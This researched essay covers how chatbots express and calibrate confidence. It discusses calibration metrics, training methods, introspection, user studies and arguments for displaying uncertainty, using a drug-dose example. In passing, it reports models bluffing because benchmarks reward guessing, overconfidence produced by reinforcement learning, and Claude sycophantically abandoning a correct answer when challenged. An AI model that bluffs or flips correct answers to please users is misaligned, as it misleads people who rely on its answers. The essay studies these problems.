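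Per 100 questions, the chatbot would show about 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones and withhold 59. About one in eight of the answers it showed would be wrong, because the 5% is a share of all questions, including those the chatbot refused. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of the right answers. That share falls below 5% only at an AUROC of about 0.95 or higher.

Their alternative is to keep the answers and state the uncertainty. Withholding 100 answers that each have a 60% chance of being right removes 60 good answers along with 40 bad ones, while a hedge such as "I think, but I'm not certain" leaves all 100 available with a warning. They want to eliminate confident errors, and they consider a wrong answer with a suitable hedge only a failed hypothesis.

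That would be true of any calibrated label. The argument for faithful confidence in particular is that it is more feasible. A model may lack the knowledge of the world it needs to tell whether a dose is right, but it needs only information about its own computation to report that it would give a different dose four times in ten. Yona and colleagues think developers can solve the second problem even if the first has no complete solution.

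### When a faithful report misleads

A faithful confidence figure is high even for a learned error, because the model repeats the error in every attempt. Yona and colleagues concede this and call such cases honest mistakes, which only more knowledge can fix. But the patient doesn't know whether the answer is one of these mistakes. To them, "I'm confident" sounds like evidence about the drug, though under the faithful reading it means only that the model would give the same answer again.

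How much this matters depends on how often models repeat their errors. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained one version of GPT-4.1-mini to state how many of its ten sampled answers agreed, which is close to faithful confidence. They trained another to state the accuracy they had measured at that level of agreement. On college-level exam questions, for instance, eight of ten answers might agree when accuracy was only 35%.

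On new questions from the same three sources, the version that reported raw agreement had an ECE of 0.23 to 0.40, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the corrected version. AUROC hardly differed, so raw agreement ranked the answers usefully but overstated how likely they were to be right. The researchers had removed some of the questions on which all ten answers matched, so the size of the gap would be different in ordinary use. Still, this is good evidence that a model's own confidence needs correcting against graded answers before it is displayed, at least if readers will take the number as the chance that an answer is right.

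Yona and colleagues also answer the objection that the search for better signals should continue because the activations may hold a representation of truth that current probes miss. They doubt that a single such representation covers every obscure fact, and point out that probes for truthfulness generalize poorly to new material. However, the ceiling they describe does not apply to every task. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.95 on two sets of competition mathematics problems after special training. These results do not refute the claim about factual questions, because solving a mathematics problem differs from recalling a fact.

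Another objection is that work on expressing doubt will take effort away from making models more accurate. Yona and colleagues reply that companies already have strong reasons to pursue accuracy and that the two aims support each other. They answer the complaint that people prefer decisive answers by arguing that a hedge can apply to one date or one line of code without cluttering the rest.

They also warn that a model might learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, regardless of its own uncertainty. Such hedging fails the standard of faithfulness. It might still be a useful warning for someone asking about an unusual drug, because a confidence score that is right on average tends to be less reliable on rare subjects.

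### Right on average, wrong for rare drugs

Whether a confidence score is calibrated depends on the set of questions it is tested on. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions about doses and marks every answer 90%. It gets 855 of the 900 questions about common drugs right, but only 45 of the 100 about rare drugs. In total, 900 of the 1,000 answers are right, so the label is perfectly calibrated on this set. Yet a patient who asks about a rare drug sees "90%" beside an answer that has a 45% chance of being right. At a specialist clinic where half the questions concern rare drugs, only 70% of the same model's answers would be right, though all would still be marked 90%.

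Separate labels, 95% for common drugs and 45% for rare ones, would be calibrated for both groups. They would also raise the AUROC over all 1,000 answers from 0.50 to 0.75. But they would not help a user tell a good answer about a rare drug from a bad one, because every answer within a group has the same label. A respectable AUROC on a test that mixes easy and hard topics can therefore come entirely from telling the topics apart.

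The figures are invented, but there is a theoretical reason to expect the pattern. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody could work out from other facts. It shows that a model with calibrated text probabilities will produce false statements of this kind at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has completed only its first stage of training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The starting dose of a rarely prescribed drug is more like a birthday than like arithmetic in this respect, though both papers contain general arguments about facts and neither tests drug doses.

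Measured calibration varies widely between tests. Steyvers and colleagues found that, before any extra training, GPT-4.1-mini had an expected calibration error of 0.10 on questions about common misconceptions, 0.23 on medical questions and 0.33 on legal ones. A company that truthfully advertised the first figure would badly mislead a lawyer.

The remedy is to test each group the display will serve separately, which requires graded answers for each one. A hundred graded answers about rare drugs would give an estimate of accuracy on that group only to within about ten percentage points either way. Groups that nobody thought to separate would remain a problem even with a larger sample.

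### How training disturbs calibration

Pretraining, the first stage of training, pushes a model towards calibration. It minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of real text. If the model gave too much probability to a whole class of statements, scaling those probabilities down would lower the average, so training tends to remove the bias. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for a single threshold, which is a weaker condition than an ECE of zero.

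Post-training can undo the match between a model's probabilities and its accuracy. A chart in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, compares the model before and after reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities followed its accuracy closely, but after reinforcement learning they no longer did.

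Kalai and colleagues attribute much of models' overconfident error to how the field grades them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore expects 0.2 points from guessing and none from admitting doubt. Guessing scores better on average however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined grade this way. The tenth gives partial credit for admitting ignorance, though perhaps less than it gives a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

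They propose that each question should state a confidence target *t* and that a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a chance *p* of being right, an answer is then worth

$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a target of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. The argument shows that current tests reward bluffing. It does not measure how much of the overconfidence in today's models comes from the tests.

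Human ratings may also encourage models to sound confident. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and automatic graders trained on these ratings favor the same answers.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers is behind much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and coding. Ma and colleagues (2026) applied it to the open model Qwen3-8B, and the model's average confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They argue that the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one correct answer, and that the resulting near-certainty carries over to similar questions where the answer is wrong.

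Whether calibration improved here depends on the measure. Over five sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 49% to 60% and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Because ECE can fall simply when more answers are right, Ma and colleagues also counted only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy. By that measure, overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

Whether reasoning training harms calibration depends on the training method. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on trivia questions. A model trained only by reinforcement learning had an expected calibration error of 0.156, which was 0.042 higher than its counterpart's. Training only on worked examples also worsened calibration, but following worked examples with reinforcement learning improved it.

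Part of the trouble may be that models are too confident in their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies this overconfidence as a basic cause of miscalibration in models trained to follow instructions, and proposes a way to reduce it without retraining.

### Training models to report confidence better

Steyvers and colleagues produced the corrected version of GPT-4.1-mini described above with fairly little computation. They had the model answer each training question ten times, took the most common answer and recorded its share of the ten. They then found how often answers with that share were right, added a little random noise to that figure, and trained the model to state the answer with the result as its confidence. The training set contained 2,000 exam questions, 2,000 school mathematics problems and 800 trivia questions. Only training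 requires repeated sampling, so the finished model can give a user an answer and a confidence in one attempt.

On new questions of the same kinds, ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.05 for exam questions, from 0.75 to 0.04 for mathematics and from 0.41 to 0.08 for trivia. AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 for exam questions, from 0.53 to 0.76 for mathematics and from 0.75 to 0.83 for trivia. Accuracy stayed about the same, as expected, because the model was trained on its own most common answers. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, also improved.

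The gains shrank on subjects outside the training data. A second task helped: shown two questions, the model had to say which it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on either task alone did not improve performance on the other, which suggests that the model had not acquired one general sense of its own reliability. Training on both gave the best results for GPT-4.1-mini on new subjects:

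| Question set | Measure | Before training | Trained to state a figure | Trained on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | ECE | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Medical | AUROC | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Legal | ECE | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Legal | AUROC | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Common misconceptions | ECE | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Common misconceptions | AUROC | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

On misconceptions, the training improved discrimination but made calibration worse. An expected calibration error of 0.15 on medical questions is too large for a display that prints percentages beside drug doses. A deployer could use such a model to decide which answers to check first, but would have to measure accuracy again on its own users' questions before showing the percentages.

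Other researchers include confidence in the reinforcement learning reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes one such method, RLCR, in which the model states a confidence with each answer and the reward depends on both the answer's correctness and a proper score for the confidence. When Ma and colleagues tested RLCR on competition problems, it reduced their measure of overconfidence from 0.510 to 0.214, but accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. They argue that when a model is overconfident, training for accuracy and training for calibration push the same parameters in opposite directions.

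Their method rewards correctness and calibration separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reward for correctness adjusts only the text before the marker, and the reward for calibration only the text after it. The target confidence combines whether that answer was right with the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same question. Average ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the untrained model's stated confidence, and accuracy matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning. The tests covered only mathematics and programming, with separate training for each, so they don't show how the method would do on medical facts.

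Developers can also choose a reward to bias a model's confidence in one direction. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tests a range of rewards, some favouring overconfidence and others underconfidence, and finds that the trained models tend to lean the way the reward favours. A developer could make a medical chatbot more cautious by choosing a reward that favours underconfidence.

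Liu, Caciularu and colleagues aimed for faithfulness instead in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026). Their models put a confidence figure after every sentence, and training mainly rewards figures that match how consistently the model makes the same claim across attempts. The model also predicts how faithful its own figures are. When a reply is more faithful than average, training gives that reply more weight if the prediction was accurate. Smaller rewards protect correctness and calibration.

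They trained on 2,000 factual questions from one collection and tested on ten sets, including mathematics and science. On a refined version of cMFG, where 1 is perfect, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. Without the self-prediction step, the same training reached 0.77 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to bring out honest hedging. In a second stage, another model turned the confidence figures into phrases suited to the reader, with almost no loss of faithfulness.

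Faithfulness thus seems to carry over to new subjects better than calibration did in the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues. This fits the argument that a model can learn to report its own state more easily than the state of the world. However, the Brier scores that Liu and colleagues report compare accuracy with how consistently the model answered, not with the confidence figures it stated, so they don't show whether answers marked 80% were right 80% of the time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between faithful and accurate confidence, and say the priority between them depends on the application.

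## The argument for showing confidence

The main argument for showing users a confidence signal has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Users must decide how far to rely on each answer.
2. Without a signal of reliability, they guess from misleading cues.
3. The system holds information that would improve the guess.
4. Users who saw this information would rely on answers more appropriately.
5. So there is reason to show it.

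The conclusion is modest, since showing something may have drawbacks that outweigh the reason for it, or there may be an easier remedy. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues made a similar case in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2021), before chatbots were common. They argued that people who treat all of a system's predictions alike will rely too much on the bad ones and too little on the good ones, and that a doctor could use a diagnostic system better by looking at its uncertainty first. They said the benefit depends on calibrated estimates and effective communication, and much of the dispute is about whether a chatbot could meet those conditions.

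### Deciding how far to rely on an answer

The patient with the labetalol prescription can take the dose from the screen or look it up first. Suppose that looking it up always gives the right answer and costs $c$ in time and trouble, and that acting on a wrong answer costs $L$. If the chatbot's answer has a chance $p$ of being right, checking is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)L > c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

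Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 75 of them right, and that checking an answer costs $1 while accepting a wrong one costs $5. Checking is then worthwhile when an answer is less than 80% likely to be right. A user who knows only that 75% of the answers are right should therefore check them all, which costs $100. If a calibrated display marks half the answers as 90% likely to be right and half as 60%, the user can accept the first half, where five mistakes cost $25, and check the second half for $50, which reduces the total to $75.

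How much the labels save depends on how bad a mistake would be compared with having to check. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold for skipping a check rises to 95%, and the user should check everything with or without the labels. If it is only twice as bad, the threshold is 50% and they should check nothing. A label helps only when it moves an answer across the user's threshold. Someone with the leaflet in the box can check the labetalol dose in a minute, so even a label of 95% would be a poor reason not to.

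Real users may never make this decision answer by answer. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review that has not been peer-reviewed, argues that people come to language models with prior beliefs and a wish to save effort, and ask leading questions. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports a warning from Aalto University researchers that stopping at one prompt limits ChatGPT's usefulness more than users realise. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people's confidence in the system grew after they saw its advice, whether they had asked for it or the researchers had assigned it. Such trust may be in the tool rather than in any single answer.

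But a person who never thinks about reliability still relies on every answer to some extent, so the premise holds as a description of users' situation. The objection is stronger against a later step in the argument, because someone who never asks whether to trust an answer may not look at a confidence label either.

### What people infer when nothing tells them

The best evidence on how people guess at a machine's confidence comes from the seven experiments in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026). In the basic version, participants tried to spot a faint striped pattern in one of two patches of visual noise. They then watched another agent do the same task and rated, from 0 to 100, how confident it was in each choice. The researchers presented the agent as a person in some blocks and as a machine in others, but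 generated its accuracy and response times the same way in both.

| Experiment | Participants | Task and description of the machine | Confidence attributed to the machine | Confidence attributed to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | Spotting the pattern; a robot with human-like timing | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| 2 | 109 | Spotting the pattern; a robot with fast, regular timing | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| 3 | 56 | Spotting the pattern; a "computer algorithm", not pictured | 56.8 | 48.0 |
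| 4 | 59 | Comparing the populations of two countries; an algorithm | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| 6 | 60 | Naming the emotion on a face; an algorithm | 69.9 | 70.3 |

The difference on the emotions task was not statistically significant overall. On the other tasks, people judged the machine more confident for identical behaviour, though by only four points on general knowledge, the task closest to asking a chatbot a question.

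In the first experiment, quick choices also drew higher confidence ratings than slow ones, especially for the robot. To test whether presumed ability explained the effect, Colombatto and Fleming had 57 people watch two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then right 65% of the time, but participants still rated the formerly better one's confidence at 58.9 and the other's at 55.1. So a reputation for accuracy does raise the confidence people see, but here a gap of 25 percentage points in past accuracy made a difference of less than four points.

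People can see an adviser as confident without thinking it is right. The fifth experiment comes closer to measuring reliance, because its 52 participants could revise their own choices after hearing advice. They reversed about 30% of the choices the adviser disagreed with, and did so more often when the adviser was an algorithm than when it was a person, although the two gave equally good advice.

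None of this involved a chatbot, and the participants showed some judgment. They rated correct choices higher than errors (an average of 55.3 against 44.6), and they expected more confidence on easy items only when the agent got them right, which is also how confidence behaves in people. The excess credit they gave machines was largest at the start and shrank as they watched, but it didn't disappear. Regular chatbot users have had far longer to learn, but the participants could look at the patches and judge for themselves, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a drug seldom finds out whether the answer was right.

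It is also unclear whether faster answers would make chatbot users trust them more or less. NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* reports that brief delays made chatbot answers seem more thoughtful and more useful. A delay may come from busy servers or a long chain of thought, and neither reliably indicates an error. OpenAI now gives faster replies when ChatGPT has a "high-confidence answer ready", so speed may carry some information about confidence, but users have no way to interpret it.

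Misleading cues don't by themselves justify showing a confidence figure beside each answer, and this is the harder problem for the argument. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that telling people how accurate the system is overall could prevent the inflated impressions. They also propose flagging answers that users are likely to overrate, such as those that arrive quickly.

### What models know and what users think they know

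*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from actual language-model text. It predates some of the same researchers' training experiments on GPT-4.1-mini and later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). The models it used, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 and GPT-4o-mini, are all now old.

The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States and gave each 40 questions. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and their confidence was measured by the probability of the chosen letter. GPT-4o answered trivia questions, and its confidence was measured by a P(True) score. Participants never saw these scores. They read each question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

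| Model | Measure | Model's score | Users, default explanation | Users, wording matched to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM2 | AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o | AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With the default explanations, users were only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' confidence scores distinguished them fairly well. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap, and it is large for all three models. The calibration gap is the difference between users and models in expected calibration error (ECE). It is large on the exam questions, mainly because users overestimated the answers' accuracy, but small on trivia.

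The choice of questions probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The researchers picked questions to cover the range of model confidence roughly evenly, which left the models right only 50% to 63% of the time. GPT-4o answered 85% of a larger trivia sample correctly. A participant who expected the usual accuracy would have been too trusting on the selected questions and about right on the larger sample. The discrimination gap is harder to explain by the choice of questions.

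A second set of experiments varied the explanations. Each came in one of three lengths and opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". With GPT-3.5, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short one 34, while the briefest had about nine and gave only the answer and the phrase. People were more confident in short explanations than in the bare phrase, and most confident in long ones, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare phrase. This is the most direct evidence that users guess from misleading cues, because every chatbot answer has a length.

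The wording also strongly affected users' confidence, which fell from "sure" to "somewhat sure" to "not sure" with all three models. The last column of the table shows the results when the wording followed the model's score. Users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their calibration improved. On trivia, they were better calibrated than the score itself, which was somewhat too low.

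However, no participant used a chatbot whose wording followed its confidence. Each saw a mixture of wordings, and the researchers afterwards kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match at confidence scores up to 0.65 and "sure" at scores above 0.75. The researchers chose these cut-offs to give the best results on the same data, which inflates the results. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUROC was 0.649 and the ECE 0.203, still better than the default explanations, but by a smaller margin. An additional experiment with 81 people, in which GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, produced similar results.

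Matching the wording to the score helped participants tell when the model was likely to be wrong, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. On the exam questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's. They went with the model's answer 82% of the time and scored about the same as it did, 51% against 52% with GPT-3.5 and 45% against 47% with PaLM2. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They didn't know the subject well enough to supply the right answer when they doubted the model's.

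### Whether the score is the information users need

The gap in AUROC is good evidence that the system had information its users lacked, at least for these models and questions. The objection is that a score computed from a model can leave out much of what makes an answer unreliable. Pinhanez (2021), in *Expose Uncertainty, Instill Distrust, Avoid Explanations*, wants interfaces to disclose uncertainty but warns that a model's confidence level is not the same as real uncertainty, which includes mistakes in the training data and changes in the world since training. His example is software for predicting share prices, which became much less reliable when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Similarly, if regulators changed the starting dose of a drug tomorrow, a model that had learned the old dose well could keep giving it with a high score. Pinhanez concedes that working out the real uncertainty is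 sometimes harder than the problem the system was built to solve.

Bhatt and colleagues are stricter about calibration than about completeness. They argue that showing a badly calibrated estimate cannot make a system transparent, because it gives people false information. Confidence estimates may also be best calibrated on the questions where users need them least. Oppenheimer, a researcher quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, said that a chatbot asked for the population of London would have searched the web and given a perfect answer with perfectly calibrated confidence. He contrasted this with questions about future events, such as who will win the next Academy Awards.

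These objections rule out many displays, but they don't refute the premise. It requires only that the information improve on the user's guess, which is a low bar at an AUROC of about 0.59. But a user who mistakes a partial signal for a complete one could still end up worse off, and measuring the signal alone can't show whether that happens.

### What better reliance would take

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that better information leads to better reliance. One reason is that a confidence display may change how confident people are in their own judgement. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' self-confidence followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed raised after the AI was removed. Immediate feedback on results reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. According to *Accurate but Not Confident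 or Confident but Not Accurate?* (Cheatle and Banks, 2026), people need to evaluate their own performance accurately to rely on AI appropriately. A display that distorts this self-assessment could therefore make reliance worse, even if the confidence it shows is calibrated.

A truthful display can also drive people away from a useful system. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a tool that estimates the stage of a patient's breast cancer and shows a 95% confidence interval. For many healthy patients, the interval might include early-stage cancer, and doctors who saw this repeatedly might start overriding the tool every time. They suggest that a narrower range might suit this task better.

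To support the premise, an experiment would have to randomly assign people to see the same answers with or without a working confidence signal. It should count accepted errors and rejected correct answers separately, because a display that only made people more suspicious would reduce the first and increase the second. Participants need a way to act on their doubts, such as a source that takes some time to consult. The answers should include confident errors about as often as real models make them. A fair test would also compare the display with simpler measures, such as shorter answers or a statement of the system's overall accuracy.

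The work of Steyvers and colleagues meets few of these conditions, since it simulated the matching and gave participants no way to look things up. It shows that wording can move people's estimates in the right direction. The experiments on display formats address whether a live display would also change what people accept and what they check.

### Candour

Another argument for disclosure is that stating an uncertain answer flatly can mislead users, whatever they would do with a confidence estimate. Suppose a pharmacist thinks 100 mg is probably the right starting dose but has real doubts, and tells a customer flatly that it is 100 mg. Customers take a flat statement to mean that the speaker has no serious doubt, so the pharmacist has misled this one even if the dose is right. A chatbot that writes the same sentence when its confidence is 60% seems to mislead its user in the same way.

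Pinhanez asked Google for the world's gross domestic product and got about 84.5 trillion dollars in English and 226 trillion in Portuguese. The Portuguese figure was for total wealth. Google presented each figure as the answer, but introducing it as a related answer would have shown users that the match was doubtful. Pinhanez thinks companies often hide uncertainty deliberately to make their systems look better.

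The comparison with the pharmacist assumes that the speaker has the doubt. That is false for sampling agreement, because no single reply contains the fact that a model would give 100 mg in 70 attempts out of 100. Somebody has to run the attempts to find out. Token probabilities exist inside the computation, but a model may be unable to report them. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a demanding test for this ability, requiring a model to report its own state better than a different model that sees the same text. One of its experiments applies the test to temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. A model writes a sentence and then judges the temperature used to generate it, while other models make the same judgment from the same prompt and sentence.

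The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. It reports that Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and the results suggested that it used information an observer of that behaviour would lack. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes answer accurately about a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations. It also warns that models may make up claims about their inner states because they learned from text in which people describe theirs.

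Something inside a model may work like doubt. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind strengthened or weakened the internal signals linked to confidence. The models declined fewer questions when the signals were stronger and more when they were weaker. This shows that the signals influence behaviour, but not that a model can put them into words. A model's tone can also change without new evidence. In *Honest Non-Signals*, Mishra (2026) showed Claude two circles of different sizes, and it correctly said which was bigger. When he asked whether it was sure, it apologised and said they were the same size.

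The argument is stronger when applied to the company that develops the model. The company can run the hundred attempts and read the probabilities, and its training and design choices affect how certain an answer sounds. It can therefore mislead users whether or not the model has doubts, and whatever honesty rules it writes for the model. The comparison with the pharmacist is close if the company has a score of 60% for an answer and gives users the answer without qualification.

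A company that never computes a confidence score isn't hiding doubt about any particular answer. But it knows that its product sounds just as sure when it is wrong as when it is right, and candour would require it to say so, perhaps in a general warning. Candour alone doesn't require companies to measure confidence, and a rule based only on candour would give them a reason not to. A duty to compute confidence therefore needs another basis, such as a duty to take care of the people who will act on the answers. It also wouldn't be candid for a company to show a raw score of 95% that it knows is inflated.

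### The doctor with a tentative diagnosis

If a doctor thinks one diagnosis is more likely than another but states it as settled, the patient may start treatment or turn down a second opinion without knowing there was a decision to make. The doctor has misled the patient and has also decided how much risk of error to accept, which was the patient's choice. Pinhanez makes a similar objection to AI systems, calling it wrong as well as dangerous to let people make decisions without knowing enough about how correct a system is.

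The argument for showing confidence has some force because users differ in how sure they need to be before relying on an answer without checking it. A company may be able to estimate the chance that an answer is right, but it rarely knows how much a mistake would harm a particular user, or how easily that user could check. The user knows both, at least roughly. If the company withholds doubtful answers, or delivers all answers in the same tone, it applies its own guess about both to everyone.

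The argument also holds despite the finding that better-informed participants made no better decisions. A patient with no medical training can't improve on the diagnosis but can wait, ask for another test or see another doctor.

But the comparison with a doctor has limits. A good doctor explains the doubt and says what would resolve it, perhaps a scan or two weeks of watching, while a bare "70%" doesn't include either. Doctors also mention uncertainty when it might change what the patient does, rather than putting a probability on every remark. So the analogy supports flagging doubts that could affect a user's decision, in plain words, more than it supports putting a percentage beside every sentence.

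Autonomy also requires that people understand what they are told. A user who misreads "85% confident" as "already checked" is making a decision based on a false belief that the display created. Letting users turn the signal on in settings would leave the choice with them, but people who don't suspect that an answer could be wrong would have little reason to look for the setting.

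## What people do when confidence is shown

Advocates of showing confidence assume that it will help users rely on answers more appropriately. Researchers have tested many displays on users, but they measure success in different ways. Some ask whether people like the display or trust the chatbot. Others record how often people accept its answers, or whether they reach correct ones. A display can improve one of these outcomes while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

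### Liking, trusting, relying and deciding correctly

A patient may like seeing "92%" beside the labetalol dose because it looks precise, and may trust the chatbot more for showing it. Neither reaction tells us whether the patient would look up a dose that was wrong. To study reliance, researchers often count how many of a participant's final answers match the chatbot's, a measure called agreement. Suppose the chatbot is right on a share $q$ of yes-or-no questions, and a user goes along with a share $a_R$ of its right answers and a share $a_W$ of its wrong ones. Then

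$$\text{agreement} = q\,a_R + (1-q)\,a_W$$

$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a_R + (1-q)(1-a_W)$$

If a chatbot is right half the time, a user who accepts 75% of its answers regardless of quality has 75% agreement and 50% accuracy. A user who accepts all the right answers and half the wrong ones has the same agreement but 75% accuracy. Higher agreement is therefore an improvement only if users are accepting more of the right answers.

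Doubt is also unusually useful on yes-or-no questions, because anyone who rejects a wrong "yes" has the right answer. When a question has more than two possible answers, rejecting one is not enough. A patient who rejects 200 mg as a starting dose still has to find out that the usual dose is 100 mg. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants had several options and could not look things up, and they became better at spotting doubtful answers without answering better themselves.

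### High and low labels on a single answer

People say they want to know when a chatbot is unsure. *When Should I Trust This?* surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users, and 79% considered knowing this important for health advice, 77% for legal matters and 42% for role-playing and games. Almost 95% checked answers at least some of the time, but asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways of checking, well behind searching the web and reading the chatbot's sources.

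The researchers also interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of confidence displays. All eight thought it would help to know how confident a chatbot was, and some said they would use this to decide how much research to do themselves. Most preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because numbers seemed more exact, but some found a percentage vague without an explanation of where it came from.

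An experiment with 5,151 US adults then measured how such displays affect people's impressions. Each participant studied one screenshot of a chatbot exchange for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol. Some participants saw a correct reply and others an incorrect one. The incorrect labetalol reply gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct dose, and said some patients might need up to 7,400 mg a day.

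Some replies had a high or low confidence label beneath them, either as plain text or in a more prominent bubble. Others had a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". A control group saw the reply alone. Right and wrong replies could both have high or low marks, so the marks didn't show whether a reply was correct.

Participants who saw a high-confidence mark rated the reply's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low-confidence mark. Correct replies also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so an arbitrary mark affected people's judgement about as much as whether the reply was correct. Both effects are small, roughly a sixth of a standard deviation.

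The format made little difference to perceived accuracy. Initial trust was highest with plain labels and lowest with percentages, the format most interviewees had preferred. This gap was also small, and neither format produced a level of trust significantly different from that with no indicator.

Participants then learned whether the reply was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a right reply and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one, and the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect. Trust fell more after an error if the reply had been marked as high-confidence. This fits the interviews, in which a 17-year-old said he would be "very mad" about a confident error and would probably not use AI again. But the interaction in the experiment was tiny, accounting for about 0.1% of the variation. It may also be partly because the high-confidence mark had raised initial trust, so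 people had more trust to lose.

Medical replies received lower ratings, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference between topics in how much a high or low confidence mark changed perceived accuracy. They still suggest that confidence displays work less well for medical questions.

Participants in this experiment didn't have to act on a reply and couldn't look anything up, so it measured trust and impressions, not reliance. They also saw only one screenshot, so they couldn't learn whether the marks were accurate. Four of the six authors did the work at Meta, which makes one of the chatbots in the survey, and one of the four has since moved to OpenAI. The results do little to promote confidence displays, but independent researchers with a working chatbot would be better placed to measure behaviour.

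### What the percentage refers to

The interviews help explain why a percentage may do little. Some participants moved between several readings of it within an hour. Applied to a labetalol reply marked "85% confident", those readings would lead to quite different behaviour:

| Reading of "85% confident" | What it would mean for the patient |
|---|---|
| This answer has an 85% chance of being right | Look the dose up if a 15% risk of error is too high |
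| 85% of the reply is accurate | Something in the reply is wrong, and it could be the dose |
| 85% of the reply comes from the cited source | The dose may not be in the source, or the source may be wrong |
| The system has already checked the answer | There is no need to look the dose up |

Weather forecasts have a similar problem. A "30% chance of rain tomorrow" normally means that any given place in the region has a three in ten chance of measurable rain at some time during the day. But it could also be read as rain over 30% of the region or for 30% of the day, which is about seven hours. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast could mislead someone who expected seven hours of rain, because "rain tomorrow" leaves out where and for how long it has to rain to count.

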